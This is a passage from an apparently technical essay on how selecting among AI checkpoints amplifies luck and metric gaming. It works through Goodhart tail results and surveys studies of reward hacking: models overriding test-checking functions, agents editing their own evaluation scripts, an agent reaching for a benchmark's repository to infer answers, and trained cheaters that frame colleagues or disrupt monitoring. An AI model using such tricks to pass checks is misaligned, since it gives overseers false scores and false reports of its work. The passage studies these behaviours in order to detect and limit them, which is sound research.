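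Roelofs and colleagues found little adaptation, even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions. An average over all submissions could hide a problem at the top, so they also looked at the 10% with the best public scores. In that group, some contests showed signs of mild overfitting, typically worth less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. The contests with large gaps had other defects. One had a public test set of 90 items, another drew its thousands of items from only seven people, and in a third the two parts were not random samples of the same data. Based on the contests scored on accuracy, they suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

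*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains part of this resilience. In the standard theory, when researchers fix k models in advance and test them on n items, the largest error in any score is on the order of √(log k / n). When they use earlier scores to design later models, the error can in principle reach √(k/n), which grows much faster with k. The errors on real benchmarks were far below that limit.

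One reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong on an image. The pairs agreed 85% of the time on average, whereas models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have agreed 62% of the time. Candidates from a large hyperparameter search and from an automated search over model designs were also highly similar. When two models agree on an item, that item can't favor one over the other, so there are fewer items on which luck can affect the difference between their scores.

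The size of the test set matters even more. Mania and colleagues calculated that with ImageNet's 50,000 test images, researchers could test 257,397 models, fixed in advance, and still have a 95% chance that every score was within 1 point of its true value. This calculation ignored similarity between the models, and allowing for it raised the number about fourfold.

The 2026 experiments don't overturn these findings. They cover a practice that has since become common, in which a program makes many choices using a few dozen or a few hundred items, far fewer than the 10,000 that Roelofs and colleagues had in mind.

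### Research agents and Kaggle medals

MLE-bench tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests. An agent writes and improves machine-learning programs, and it wins a medal if its final entry would have placed high enough among the human contestants. *AIRA_2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports on an earlier agent, AIRA-dojo, which searched through many programs and submitted the one with the best validation score. Its medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if it had instead submitted the program with the best score on the hidden test set.

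That gap is an upper limit on what better selection could add, because the program with the best test score was itself partly lucky on the test set, and the medals depended on that same score. Medals also exaggerate small differences, since a fraction of a point can move an entry across the threshold.

Luck explains only part of the gap. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute it partly to reuse of the validation data and partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores. They add that bugs sometimes inflated scores, and that random differences in how programs split the data let weak programs survive on a favorable split.

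AIRA₂, the new agent from Hambardzumyan and colleagues, uses one fixed data split for every program, hides the answers from the agents, and keeps a separate set of items for the final choice. Its average percentile rank against human contestants rose from 81.5 after 24 hours of search to 83.1 after 72, whereas earlier agents had stopped improving or got worse. The researchers conclude that noise in the evaluation, rather than memorization of the data, had caused the earlier decline. Although this distinguishes noise from memorization, it can't show whether luck or gaming was responsible, because the procedure that steadied the scores also stopped agents from reporting their own.

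### Why the results differ

The table lists the main results. The last column is only roughly comparable across rows because its definition varies. For GEPA, it is the measured gain minus the real gain. For the loops, it is the final score minus held-out accuracy. For checkpoints, it is the part of the lead over the last checkpoint that disappeared on new items. For Kaggle, it is the gap between public and private accuracy.

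| Study and setting | Items that decided the choice | Candidates | Luck, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang, GEPA on TREC | 16 | 91 | 26.5 |
| Hu and Tang, GEPA on TREC | 256 | 9 | −1.9 |
| Hu and Tang, greedy loops | 16 | up to 80 | 13 to 20 |
| Hu and Tang, greedy loops | 256 | up to 80 | 1 to 5 |
| Chang and colleagues, checkpoints | 250 to 2,000 | 10 to 31 | 1.3 |
| Roelofs and colleagues, Kaggle | mostly thousands or more | up to 35,000 | typically under 1 |

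The number of items explains most of the range. By the covariance formula, luck contributes k × Var(E) / SD(M) to the winner's lead, where k depends on the number of candidates. Making the selection set four times as large halves the luck when noise is much larger than the real differences between candidates, because SD(M) is then nearly all noise. When real differences dominate, the luck drops to a quarter, because Var(E) falls to a quarter while SD(M) hardly changes. Late in Hu and Tang's loops, inflation beyond that of the starting instruction was 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. It fell by a factor of about 2 and then about 4, close to the two cases. The match is only approximate, because the formula describes a single choice and the loops reuse their items.

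The number of candidates matters much less: k is 1.87 for 20 candidates and only a little over 4 for 35,000. Kaggle's largest accuracy contest had about 35,000 submissions and 249,344 public items. With so many items, the standard deviation of each score due to chance is at most 0.1 points. Even if every submission had been equally good and made independent errors, luck would have raised the top score by only about 0.4 points.

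Extra candidates can inflate the winner's score more when a search builds on its own winners. For GEPA's pool of 91 programs, Hu and Tang's formula for a single choice predicts an overstatement of 14.1 points, but they observed 26.5. GEPA had already used the validation scores to decide which programs to develop further, so the pool was full of programs that suited those 16 validation items.

Checkpoints from one run resemble one another, so they share much of their luck, but they also differ little in quality. In most of Chang and colleagues' runs, each half of the test had about 660 items and the pool had about 11 checkpoints. If 11 checkpoints were equally good, with 70% accuracy and independent errors, luck would raise the winner's score by about 2.8 points. The actual figure across all the runs was 1.29 points. Luck therefore added few points but still made up nearly all of the winner's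 lead over the last checkpoint. The ImageNet classifiers ranged from early designs to much later ones, and their real differences were large enough to show despite the noise.

For the developer with twenty checkpoints and 300 problems, independent errors would add about 5 points of luck to the winner's score if all the checkpoints were equally good. Suppose instead that for any two checkpoints, one is right and the other wrong on only one problem in ten. The luck that each checkpoint doesn't share with the others then has a standard deviation of √(0.05/300), or 1.3 points, and luck puts the winner about 2.4 points above the pool's average. The developer can check which case applies, without new test items, by counting how often pairs of checkpoints disagree.

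## How strongly gaming could be selected

Suppose the developer's selection set has about 220 problems and pairs of the twenty checkpoints again disagree on one problem in ten. The luck they don't share then has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Suppose also that true quality varies among the checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1 point and gaming with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that luck, quality and gaming are independent and normally distributed. The figures for quality and gaming are guesses.

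By the covariance formula, the winner scores on average about 3.5 points above the pool's mean. Of those points, 2.25 come from luck, 1.0 from quality and 0.25 from gaming.

### What a larger selection set does

The table shows the same calculation for larger selection sets. Each row has about four times as many problems as the row above, and the last row removes luck.

| Problems | Winner's lead | From luck | From quality | From gaming |
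|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 900 | 2.5 | 0.78 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| 3,600 | 2.2 | 0.22 | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 2.1 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.42 |

The winner's lead shrinks as luck disappears, but the parts that come from quality and gaming each grow by two thirds. The ratio between them stays at 4 to 1, the ratio of Var(Q) to Var(G). If gaming varied as much as quality, it would account for half of the remaining lead, however large the selection set.

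When gaming and quality are correlated, the ratio becomes Var(Q) + Cov(G, Q) to Var(G) + Cov(G, Q). With a correlation of −0.3 it is 8.5 to 1, because checkpoints that game more tend to be worse, which lowers their scores. With a correlation of +0.3 it is 2.9 to 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derived the same dependence on the covariance for a goal and an error that are jointly normal. They proved that if the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the score, but the correlation between the two falls toward zero among the very highest scorers. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, since choosing a high scorer still tends to yield a better goal value even when the order of the top few is a poor guide to the goal.

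### A few candidates that game heavily

Modeling gaming with a bell curve treats it as small and spread across the whole pool. In practice, it may be concentrated, with most checkpoints not gaming the metric at all and one gaining several points from a trick.

Suppose one checkpoint in twenty has such a trick, which adds a bonus b to its score, and that apart from the bonus all twenty scores are independent draws from one bell curve with standard deviation s. The trick wins if the other nineteen scores are all lower. For a given score that probability is easy to write down, and averaging it over every score the gaming checkpoint might get gives

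chance that it wins = ∫ φ(z) Φ(z + b/s)¹⁹ dz

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. The result is 5% with no bonus, 23% with a bonus of one standard deviation, 56% with two and 85% with three.

A larger selection set reduces s by reducing the luck it includes, so the same bonus makes the gaming checkpoint more likely to win. If a trick is worth 3 points and quality varies by 1 point, as before, the gaming checkpoint wins 44% of the time with 220 problems, where s is 1.8. It wins 69% of the time with 900 problems and 85% with unlimited problems.

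Selection depends on the bonus minus any loss of quality that comes with it. If the trick adds 2 points but the checkpoint that uses it is 3 points worse than the average of the others, that checkpoint is selected 1.6% of the time with 220 problems and 0.5% of the time with unlimited problems. A larger selection set makes the result depend more on the checkpoints' expected scores, so gaming is less likely to be selected when the loss of quality exceeds the bonus and more likely when the bonus exceeds the loss.

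Statisticians rely on this property when they plan comparisons. One standard method, which Milton and Rizvi trace to a 1954 paper by Bechhofer, sets the sample size so that the best population is selected with a required probability whenever its lead over the second best is at least a chosen amount. For twenty checkpoints with accuracies near 70% and independent errors, a developer needs about 2,500 problems to have a 90% chance of selecting one that is 3 points ahead of all the rest. That lead is measured in the long-run score, Q + G, so a checkpoint that is 3 points ahead through gaming has the same 90% chance of being selected.

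Rare gaming also breaks the fixed ratio between quality and gaming. Suppose each checkpoint independently has a 5% chance of having a trick worth 2.3 points. Gaming then has a standard deviation of 0.5, just as in the first example, but it is concentrated in a few checkpoints. Numerical integration gives these results for the winner of twenty:

| How gaming is distributed | Problems | Quality above pool average | Gaming above pool average |
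|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 220 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Bell curve | Unlimited | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| 5% of checkpoints, 2.3 points each | 220 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 5% of checkpoints, 2.3 points each | Unlimited | 1.33 | 0.99 |

When gaming is rare but has the same variance, the winner has about twice as much excess gaming. A developer who knew only the standard deviation of gaming and put it into the covariance formula would underestimate this excess by about half. Removing the luck also lowers the ratio of quality to gaming from about 2:1 to 1.3:1 and raises the chance that the winner uses the trick from 26% to 48%.

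A bonus can be far larger than any of these. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which one prompt rewrite raised the share of explanations that passed an LLM judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The rewrite had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. If one candidate in a pool has a 57-point advantage, it will win with a selection set of almost any size.

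### Why the tails matter

How much a bonus helps in a larger pool depends on how quickly very high scores become rare (the tail of the scores). We can measure this help as the factor by which a bonus b multiplies a candidate's chance of passing a threshold that few ordinary candidates pass. The winner of a pool of N usually comes from about the top 1/N of scores, so raising the threshold is roughly like enlarging the pool.

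If scores follow a bell curve, this ratio grows with the threshold, because each further point is harder to reach than the last. If the tail is exponential, each further point is equally hard to reach, and the ratio stays at exp(b/scale), where the scale is the distance over which the chance of exceeding a score falls by a factor of about 2.7. If the tail follows a power law, the chance of exceeding a score t falls like a fixed power of 1/t, and the ratio tends to 1 as the threshold rises. The next table gives the ratio for a bonus of one standard deviation, using 1/t³ for the power law.

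| Tail of the scores | Top 1 in 20 | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 5.2 | 18 | 87 |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

If the scores of checkpoints that don't game the metric follow a bell curve, a modest boost from gaming has more effect on which checkpoint is selected as the number of candidates grows. If those scores have a power-law tail, the boost soon becomes irrelevant because some checkpoint that doesn't game the metric gets an extreme score anyway.

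This assumes that the bonus is fixed. Gaming may instead have a heavy tail, with a few candidates gaming far more than the rest. How strongly selection favors gaming then depends on how the tail of gaming compares with the tail of quality. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa analyzed that comparison in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). They write the score as V + X, where V is true value and X is an error, so X includes both gaming and luck. They consider all options that score above a threshold, rather than the best of N, and let the threshold rise without limit.

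Their intuition is that if value and error both follow bell curves, a very high total usually combines a fair amount of each, because an extreme amount of either is disproportionately rare. If the tails are heavy, one extreme amount is more likely than two fairly large ones, so a very high total is almost all value or almost all error, depending on which has the heavier tail.

They proved two results, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) restates. Both assume that value and error are independent and that value has a finite average.

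1. Suppose the error is subexponential, which means roughly that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them alone is huge. Suppose also that the tail of value is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a linear factor. Then as the threshold rises, the average value of the options that pass falls back to the average of all options.
2. Suppose the tail of the error is lighter than any exponential, as a bell curve is, and that value has no upper limit. Then the average value of the options that pass rises without limit.

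In the first case, selection eventually achieves nothing. Readers objected to calling this catastrophic, since nothing is worse than it was before selection. The term was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an earlier skill entirely. A technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, shows that under independence the selected options can never be worse on average than a random pick.

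### How far the theorems apply

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and Thomas and Kwa call it a strong one. Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which removing the error from some options, a seemingly harmless change, makes the second result fail. Value follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Error follows a bell curve with standard deviation 2 for options whose value is within 1 of the average, and is zero for all others. An option without error needs a value of 8 to score 8, which is 8 standard deviations, while a middling option needs an error of only 7 to 9, which is 3.5 to 4.5 standard deviations. Middling options therefore fill the top of the ranking, and however high the threshold, the options that pass average no more than 1 point above the mean. For checkpoints, the equivalent would be a grader that judges very good and very bad work accurately but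 is erratic in between.

Luck is unlikely to produce heavy tails, because its effect on an average over hundreds of yes-or-no problems roughly follows a bell curve. The tail that matters is therefore mostly the one produced by gaming. A score capped at 100% can't have an infinite tail, so the practical question is how scores are distributed within the range that a pool of checkpoints can reach.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models. One model scored 30,000 random strings, and the other scored both random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, though one test on random strings was ambiguous. By their second result, harder selection should have kept helping if error was light-tailed and independent of value. But Gao and colleagues had found that selecting and training against small reward models eventually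 lowered the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are not independent, because answers that exploit a grader tend to be bad.

Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out one case of this kind exactly. Their goal has an exponential tail, and the error has a power-law tail overall and tends to be larger when the goal is lower. As the selection threshold rises, the goal falls to its minimum, so hard selection does worse than a random pick. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law. In their example, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, contrary to the usual rule that heavier tails are more dangerous. How closely low quality goes with large error can matter more than how heavy the error's tail is.

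Most pools are also too small for a limit theorem to describe them. Gui and colleagues simulated choices among up to 512 options, with errors drawn from Student's t distributions. These are bell-shaped but have power-law tails, which are heavier when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is small. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality rose and then fell as the pool grew. With 30, quality was still rising at 512 options, though in theory it must eventually fall too. When score and quality were more closely correlated, quality still fell, but by less and at larger pool sizes. With exponential tails, quality levels off above the average.

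In one failing case, the error varied most among the worst options. The score still ranked pairs of options correctly 83% of the time, so a developer who tested it on typical pairs would have found little wrong.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on how fast the highest score can grow with the number of candidates. It considers tails in which the chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants. A bell curve has θ = 2, an exponential tail has θ = 1, and smaller values of θ mean heavier tails. The expected maximum of N draws then grows at most like (log N)^(1/θ). Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 multiplies that bound by 1.5 for a bell curve, by 2.3 for an exponential tail and by 5.3 when θ is one half. The reward that best-of-N selection can reach has a bound of the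 same form, but training limited only by KL divergence has no such bound when rewards are heavy-tailed. This supports the view that selection is a weaker force than training, although a 5.3-fold increase in the top score could still include a lot of gaming.

None of these results shows how often harder optimization does harm in practice. The closest figure comes from training. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimized agents in small simulated worlds for proxy rewards that differed from the true reward to varying degrees. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as they optimized harder. Their proxies were blends of the true reward and a random one, so we can infer little from this figure about the flaws of a particular judge.

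### Many rounds with a large pool

A single choice among twenty has a limited effect, but repeated selection can compound it. Suppose a developer runs an evolutionary search with a large pool, keeps the best-scoring few percent in each round, and refills the pool with variants of them. Suppose also that variants inherit any gaming from their parents, and that candidates that game are five times as likely to survive a round as those that don't. Each round then multiplies the odds of gaming by 5. If 1% of the pool games at the start, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 5 to 99, 25 to 99 and 125 to 99, so the share that games is about 5% after one round, 20% after two and 56% after three.

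Gaming doesn't have to raise scores much to produce a factor of 5. If scores follow a bell curve and only the top twentieth survive, a bonus of one standard deviation gives about that factor, as the table of tails shows. The factor rises as gaming spreads, because gaming candidates push up the score needed to survive. Once a fifth of the pool games, that score is 2 standard deviations above the average of the candidates that don't game, and the factor is 7.

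If the developer draws new test items each round, luck doesn't compound in this way, because a candidate's offspring inherit its gaming and quality but not its luck.

### Many rounds with one survivor

If only the winner of each round is kept, and its variants neither start nor stop gaming, selection can favor gaming only in the first round. Suppose each of twenty candidates has a 1% chance of gaming, and gaming again gives a bonus of one standard deviation. The first winner has about a 4.5% chance of being a candidate that games. All the next candidates are variants of that winner, so either all of them game or none do. The probability therefore stays at 4.5% in every later round, whereas in the large pool it reached 56% by the third.

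Gaming becomes more likely over time if new variants can start gaming the metrics by chance. If each variant of a parent that doesn't game them has a 1% chance of doing so, the probability that the line has started gaming is 4.5% after one round, 13% after three and 60% after twenty. This probability rises roughly linearly at first.

A gaming line is much less likely to become honest than an honest line is to start gaming. Suppose each variant of a gaming parent also has a 1% chance of losing the trick. A variant that loses it must then beat nineteen rivals that each have the bonus, which happens about 0.5% of the time. The chance that a gaming line becomes honest in any one round is therefore about 0.1%, compared with 4.5% for the reverse. Selection causes this difference, since variation alone is equally likely to add the trick or remove it.

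Hu and Tang describe lock-in, in which an incumbent with a lucky score keeps out better rivals. Gaming can have the same effect. If an incumbent gains 5 points from a judge's quirk, a rival that doesn't benefit from the quirk must be more than 5 points better to replace it. Drawing new items each round removes the incumbent's advantage from luck but not the 5 points from the quirk.

Small amounts of gaming can accumulate in such a loop too. With four new candidates per round, as in the loops of Hu and Tang, k is 1.03. If each round's variants differ as much as the checkpoints in the first example, the winner exceeds the round's average variant by an average of 0.55 points of quality and 0.14 of gaming. If the winner always replaces its parent, and the average variant is as good as its parent, twenty rounds add 11 points of quality and nearly 3 of gaming.

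In Hu and Tang's loops, rewrites after the first lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the setting. An average loss of 0.55 points per round would cancel the whole gain in quality in this example. Gaming would still rise by 0.14 points per round, so the logged metric would improve slowly and steadily by nearly 3 points, all of it from gaming. A rule that keeps the parent unless a variant beats it would slow this but not reverse it.

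Wahi distinguishes these cases by whether the exploit persists. A one-off choice among outputs can exploit a flaw in the scorer, but it doesn't affect later outputs. Once a prompt has been revised in a way that exploits the flaw, it does so on every later input, and later revisions build on that exploit.

### The missing measurements

Once a developer removes luck from the scores, the remaining variation is in Q + G. If gaming and quality are unrelated, gaming can't vary more than this total. When the repeatable part of the scores has a variance of 1.25, as in the first example, the standard deviation of gaming is at most about 1.1 points. But if checkpoints that game more tend to be worse, quality and gaming partly cancel in the score, and both could vary more than the total does.

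Nobody appears to have published how much of the logged scores in a real pool of checkpoints reflects quality and how much reflects gaming. Measuring this would require applying a trusted metric to every checkpoint, but developers usually carefully check only the winner and delete the rest. For the same reason, nobody has measured the correlation between gaming and quality or the shape of the tail of the gaming distribution. Even with such a metric, twenty checkpoints would be far too few to show the tail's shape.

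These figures are needed even when the average rate of gaming is high, because selection acts only on differences between candidates. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with penalties for the one kind of cheating that a monitor could detect. They tried several sizes of penalty and reported the setting with the highest visible reward and the least detectable cheating. That model cheated undetected on about 26% of attempts, but the results were similar for every size of penalty, so the choice of setting probably made little difference to the amount of gaming.

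How far gaming spreads over many rounds of search also depends on how often a variant keeps its parent's gaming, which is also unmeasured. The calculations above assumed that it almost always does. If half of the variants of gaming models stopped gaming each round, a factor of 5 would raise the gaming share of the large pool from 1% to about 2.4% in the first round, instead of to 5%, and that share could never settle above 40%.

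## Whether candidate models game their metrics, and how much they differ

The worked examples above used guesses for how much gaming varies among candidates. Within a single training run, gaming can go from almost none of the model's answers to most of them, and when it does, the checkpoints with the highest logged reward tend to be the ones that game. Among finished models on ordinary benchmarks, evaluators have usually found differences of a few points or less.

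### A pool with a planted flaw

A direct test requires a pool of checkpoints, a flawed metric to choose by and a trusted metric to grade the choice. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) had all three in a side analysis of 39 small training runs. The model solved short arithmetic problems, and each prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the flawed metric came from a predictor of correctness, and the other half from whether the model's answer matched the classmate's. A model that solved every problem could score at most 0.65, because it would match the classmate only 30% of the time.

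Three runs trained on this metric alone. Its value rose to 0.96 while true accuracy fell from a peak of 82% to 32%, and the final models copied the classmate almost every time. The predictor, which Wang had fitted to answers from the untrained model, also failed. The published figures imply that it rated the copied answers at about 0.92 on average.

Each run had nine checkpoints. On average, the true accuracy of the checkpoint with the highest flawed score was 12.9 points below that of the best checkpoint in the same run. When Wang used 64 checked answers, about seven per checkpoint, to correct the scores, the gap fell to 2.8 points. Luck explains little of the 12.9-point gap, since the flawed score and true accuracy came from the same 512 answers.

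The loss was probably very uneven across runs. In nine of them, the training reward was mostly or entirely the flawed metric, and accuracy collapsed. If the last checkpoint scored best on the metric in each of those nine, they account for about four fifths of the total loss, and the other 30 runs lost about 3 points each. Selecting by the same metric caused a much smaller loss where training had not taught the model to copy.

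Wang planted the flaw and gave it half the weight, so the size of the loss can't be used to estimate the loss with ordinary metrics. The analysis also compares the selected checkpoint with the best one rather than with the pool's average, so it doesn't give a value for G(c) − Ḡ. It does show that gaming alone can lead to a very bad choice of checkpoint.

### Choosing among actions

Selection without training can also favor gaming, although the evidence comes from choosing actions rather than checkpoints. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot's model proposes several short sequences of movements, an imperfect checker scores them for safety and progress, and the robot starts carrying out the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 50, the checker's score for the chosen movements kept rising, while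 an accurate simulator's score for them fell.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reports no increase in gaming when a selector model chose each of an agent's actions from several candidates. The researchers checked 2,300 attempts that had passed their tests and flagged 17 for gaming. In one attempt, however, the selector picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, reasoning that the code probably defined the expected answer.

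The difference may come from which candidates were available to select. An imperfect checker scores some movements wrongly in any large batch, so fifty candidates will usually include one that it overrates. The agents, however, rarely tried to cheat, so the selector had few such actions to pick.

### How gaming develops during training

When a model learns to game its metrics in training, researchers call it "reward hacking". *Steering RL Training* describes an open environment in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, learns to do this without being told to cheat. The model solves programming problems, and the prompt includes the name of the function that checks its solutions. A loophole lets the model write its own function with that name, which replaces the real one. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, 79% of its answers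 passed only because of the replacement, and another 14% were correct but replaced the function anyway.

Every run without countermeasures learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 steps, so checkpoints from before and after that point differ greatly in G. Correct solutions were rare, so a developer who chose by the pass rate in the flawed environment would almost never pick an early checkpoint. Choosing among the final models of several such runs would matter much less, because all of them cheated.

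Random seeds mattered more once the researchers added countermeasures. They used monitors to flag suspected cheating, then either penalized the flagged answers or excluded them from training, and ran three seeds for each method. Most runs ended either with no cheating or with cheating on 40% to 60% of problems. When they excluded answers flagged by a language model, two of the three seeds learned to cheat. When a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) did the flagging, one of the three did. These groups of seeds resemble the earlier example of a few candidates that game heavily, except that the bonus is much larger. The seed with the highest pass rate in the flawed environment would probably be one that cheats.

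Models also differ in whether they learn to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in training also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, they first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three ways to cheat, then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds for each model. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

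Both seeds of the smaller Olmo model cheated, but they behaved differently on other tests. On a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, the first seed misbehaved 65% of the time and the second 39%. On a test of whether it would disrupt monitoring, the first misbehaved 4% of the time and the second 10%. A developer who compared the two seeds by pass rate would learn little about either difference.

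In a separate setting, a run of the larger Olmo model learned to cheat and later stopped. Cheating made the tests pass, so the logged reward was probably highest in the middle of the run. If so, choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would select a model that cheats, and choosing the last checkpoint would avoid this.

### Which checkpoint the training judge would pick

Gaming a judge is less blatant than replacing a test, and harder to detect in a log. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and a judge model decided which criteria the answer met. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three frontier models graded the answers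 to 300 held-out questions against the same rubrics.

In all four runs, the training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint. With the weak judge, the panel's score peaked in mid-training, so a developer who chose by the training judge, as in *PragReST*, would have kept a later, worse checkpoint. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at its final checkpoint, so choosing by that judge's score worked well by this measure.

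Gaming of the weak judge also increased during training. Of the rubric items that this judge newly credited from one medical checkpoint to the next, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39% at the start of training and 65% later. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Even a strong judge can favor worse answers if the rubric is flawed. The panel of frontier models compared the original model with the final medical checkpoint from the strong judge's run. It preferred the checkpoint on 86% of questions when grading by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when comparing the answers without one. It found the checkpoint's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded things that an answer included, and only 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was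 absent. If the goal is overall quality, choosing between these two models by rubric score would pick the wrong one.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the models on their panel may share the training judge's preferences. But in *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with other models. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and graded its answers every 20 steps with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. That peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, so part of the drop is luck, but 21.5 points is far too much for luck alone.

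### Variants of the same model

Yang and colleagues also trained three variants of each model, and their published averages allow a small test of choosing among them. One variant used every rubric item in its reward. The other two left out a random share of the items at each step, about 30% in one and 50% in the other, to stop the model from relying on a few easy ones. Three model sizes and two subjects give six pools of three variants each.

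For each variant, they report the stronger judge's average score late in training and the gap between the two judges. Their sum is the training judge's score. The table shows the result of choosing by that score in each pool. If the stronger judge approximates true quality, the third column estimates G(c) − Ḡ, because any fixed difference between the judges cancels.

| Pool | Items left out by the winner | Gap between judges, relative to pool average | Stronger judge's score, relative to pool average |
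|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | tie between none and 50% | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| 8B, science | none | +5.0 | −4.5 |
| 4B, medical | 50% | −0.4 | +1.8 |
| 4B, science | none | +3.3 | −2.5 |
| 1.7B, medical | 50% | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| 1.7B, science | none | +2.4 | −1.9 |

On average, the variant the training judge scored highest had a gap 2.0 points larger than the pool's and quality 1.3 points lower, so choosing by that judge favored gaming and slightly reduced quality. In the 8B science pool, the variants' scores differed by 7 points under the stronger judge but were within a point of one another under the training judge. The variants that gamed more were also worse, and gaming raised their training-judge scores by nearly as much as their lower quality reduced them.

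This evidence is thin because each variant is a single run, two of every three variants used a method meant to reduce gaming, and the winner in the 1.7B medical pool led by only a tenth of a point. The result also depends on which questions the developer uses to compare variants. The scores here come from benchmarks that differ from the training questions. If the developer instead chooses by the reward on questions like those in training, the winner's gap is 0.3 points smaller than the pool's average.

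Hyperparameters can create similar differences by changing when gaming begins. *SimHack* (2026), which describes a way to predict that point before training, found that it shifted with model size, learning rate and the number of answers sampled per prompt. After the same number of training steps, one setting may therefore have begun gaming when another has not, and can look better simply because it started sooner.

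### Agents that can edit their evaluation

In Atinafu and Cohen's study, agents could edit the script that scored them. The three machine-learning tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Each episode started with a fresh folder. An agent proposed changes to the files, and the system applied them, trained the model and ran the evaluation. Atinafu and Cohen compared four levels of access, first with a scripted attack and then with agents given ordinary instructions to improve the metric.

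| Access | Scripted attack: editing the evaluation | Scripted attack: reading test data in training | Ordinary agents: episodes with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | succeeded | succeeded | 50% |
| Score computed by an outside copy of the code | failed | succeeded | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | succeeded | failed | 50% |
| Both protections | failed | failed | 0% |

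The ordinary agents never tried to read test data, but they edited the evaluation in half of the episodes. When the edited evaluation produced the score, the reported score was often well above the trusted one. None of the edits succeeded once an outside copy of the evaluation computed the score, but this protection increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. In control episodes where the agent changed nothing, the full set of protections added only about 2% to the running time.

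The 50% figure includes any change to the evaluation script as an attempt, so a clumsy rewrite of the whole folder would count. The models were also small and old, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion), and the rate may be higher or lower for more capable agents.

Each figure also combines two agent designs, with 120 episodes per design for each model and level of access. The rate would be exactly 0.5 if one design edited the script in every episode and the other never did. This is a guess, because Atinafu and Cohen don't break the results down by design, and rounding could also explain the figure. But both models have the same 0.5, and if each of the 240 episodes were an independent coin flip, exactly 120 would include an edit only about 5% of the time.

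The two explanations have different consequences for selection. If one design always edits the script and the other never does, choosing between them by reported score will favor the one that edits, as it would have favored the agent that disabled its own check in the Darwin Gödel Machine. If both designs edit half of the time at random, choosing between them can't favor editing, but choosing the highest-scoring result from many episodes still can.

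### Differences between finished models

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested commercial coding agents on 154 hard programming problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. The study kept some tests hidden, used language models to flag suspicious solutions, and checked the flagged ones by hand. Nine problems had defective tests that rejected some valid answers.

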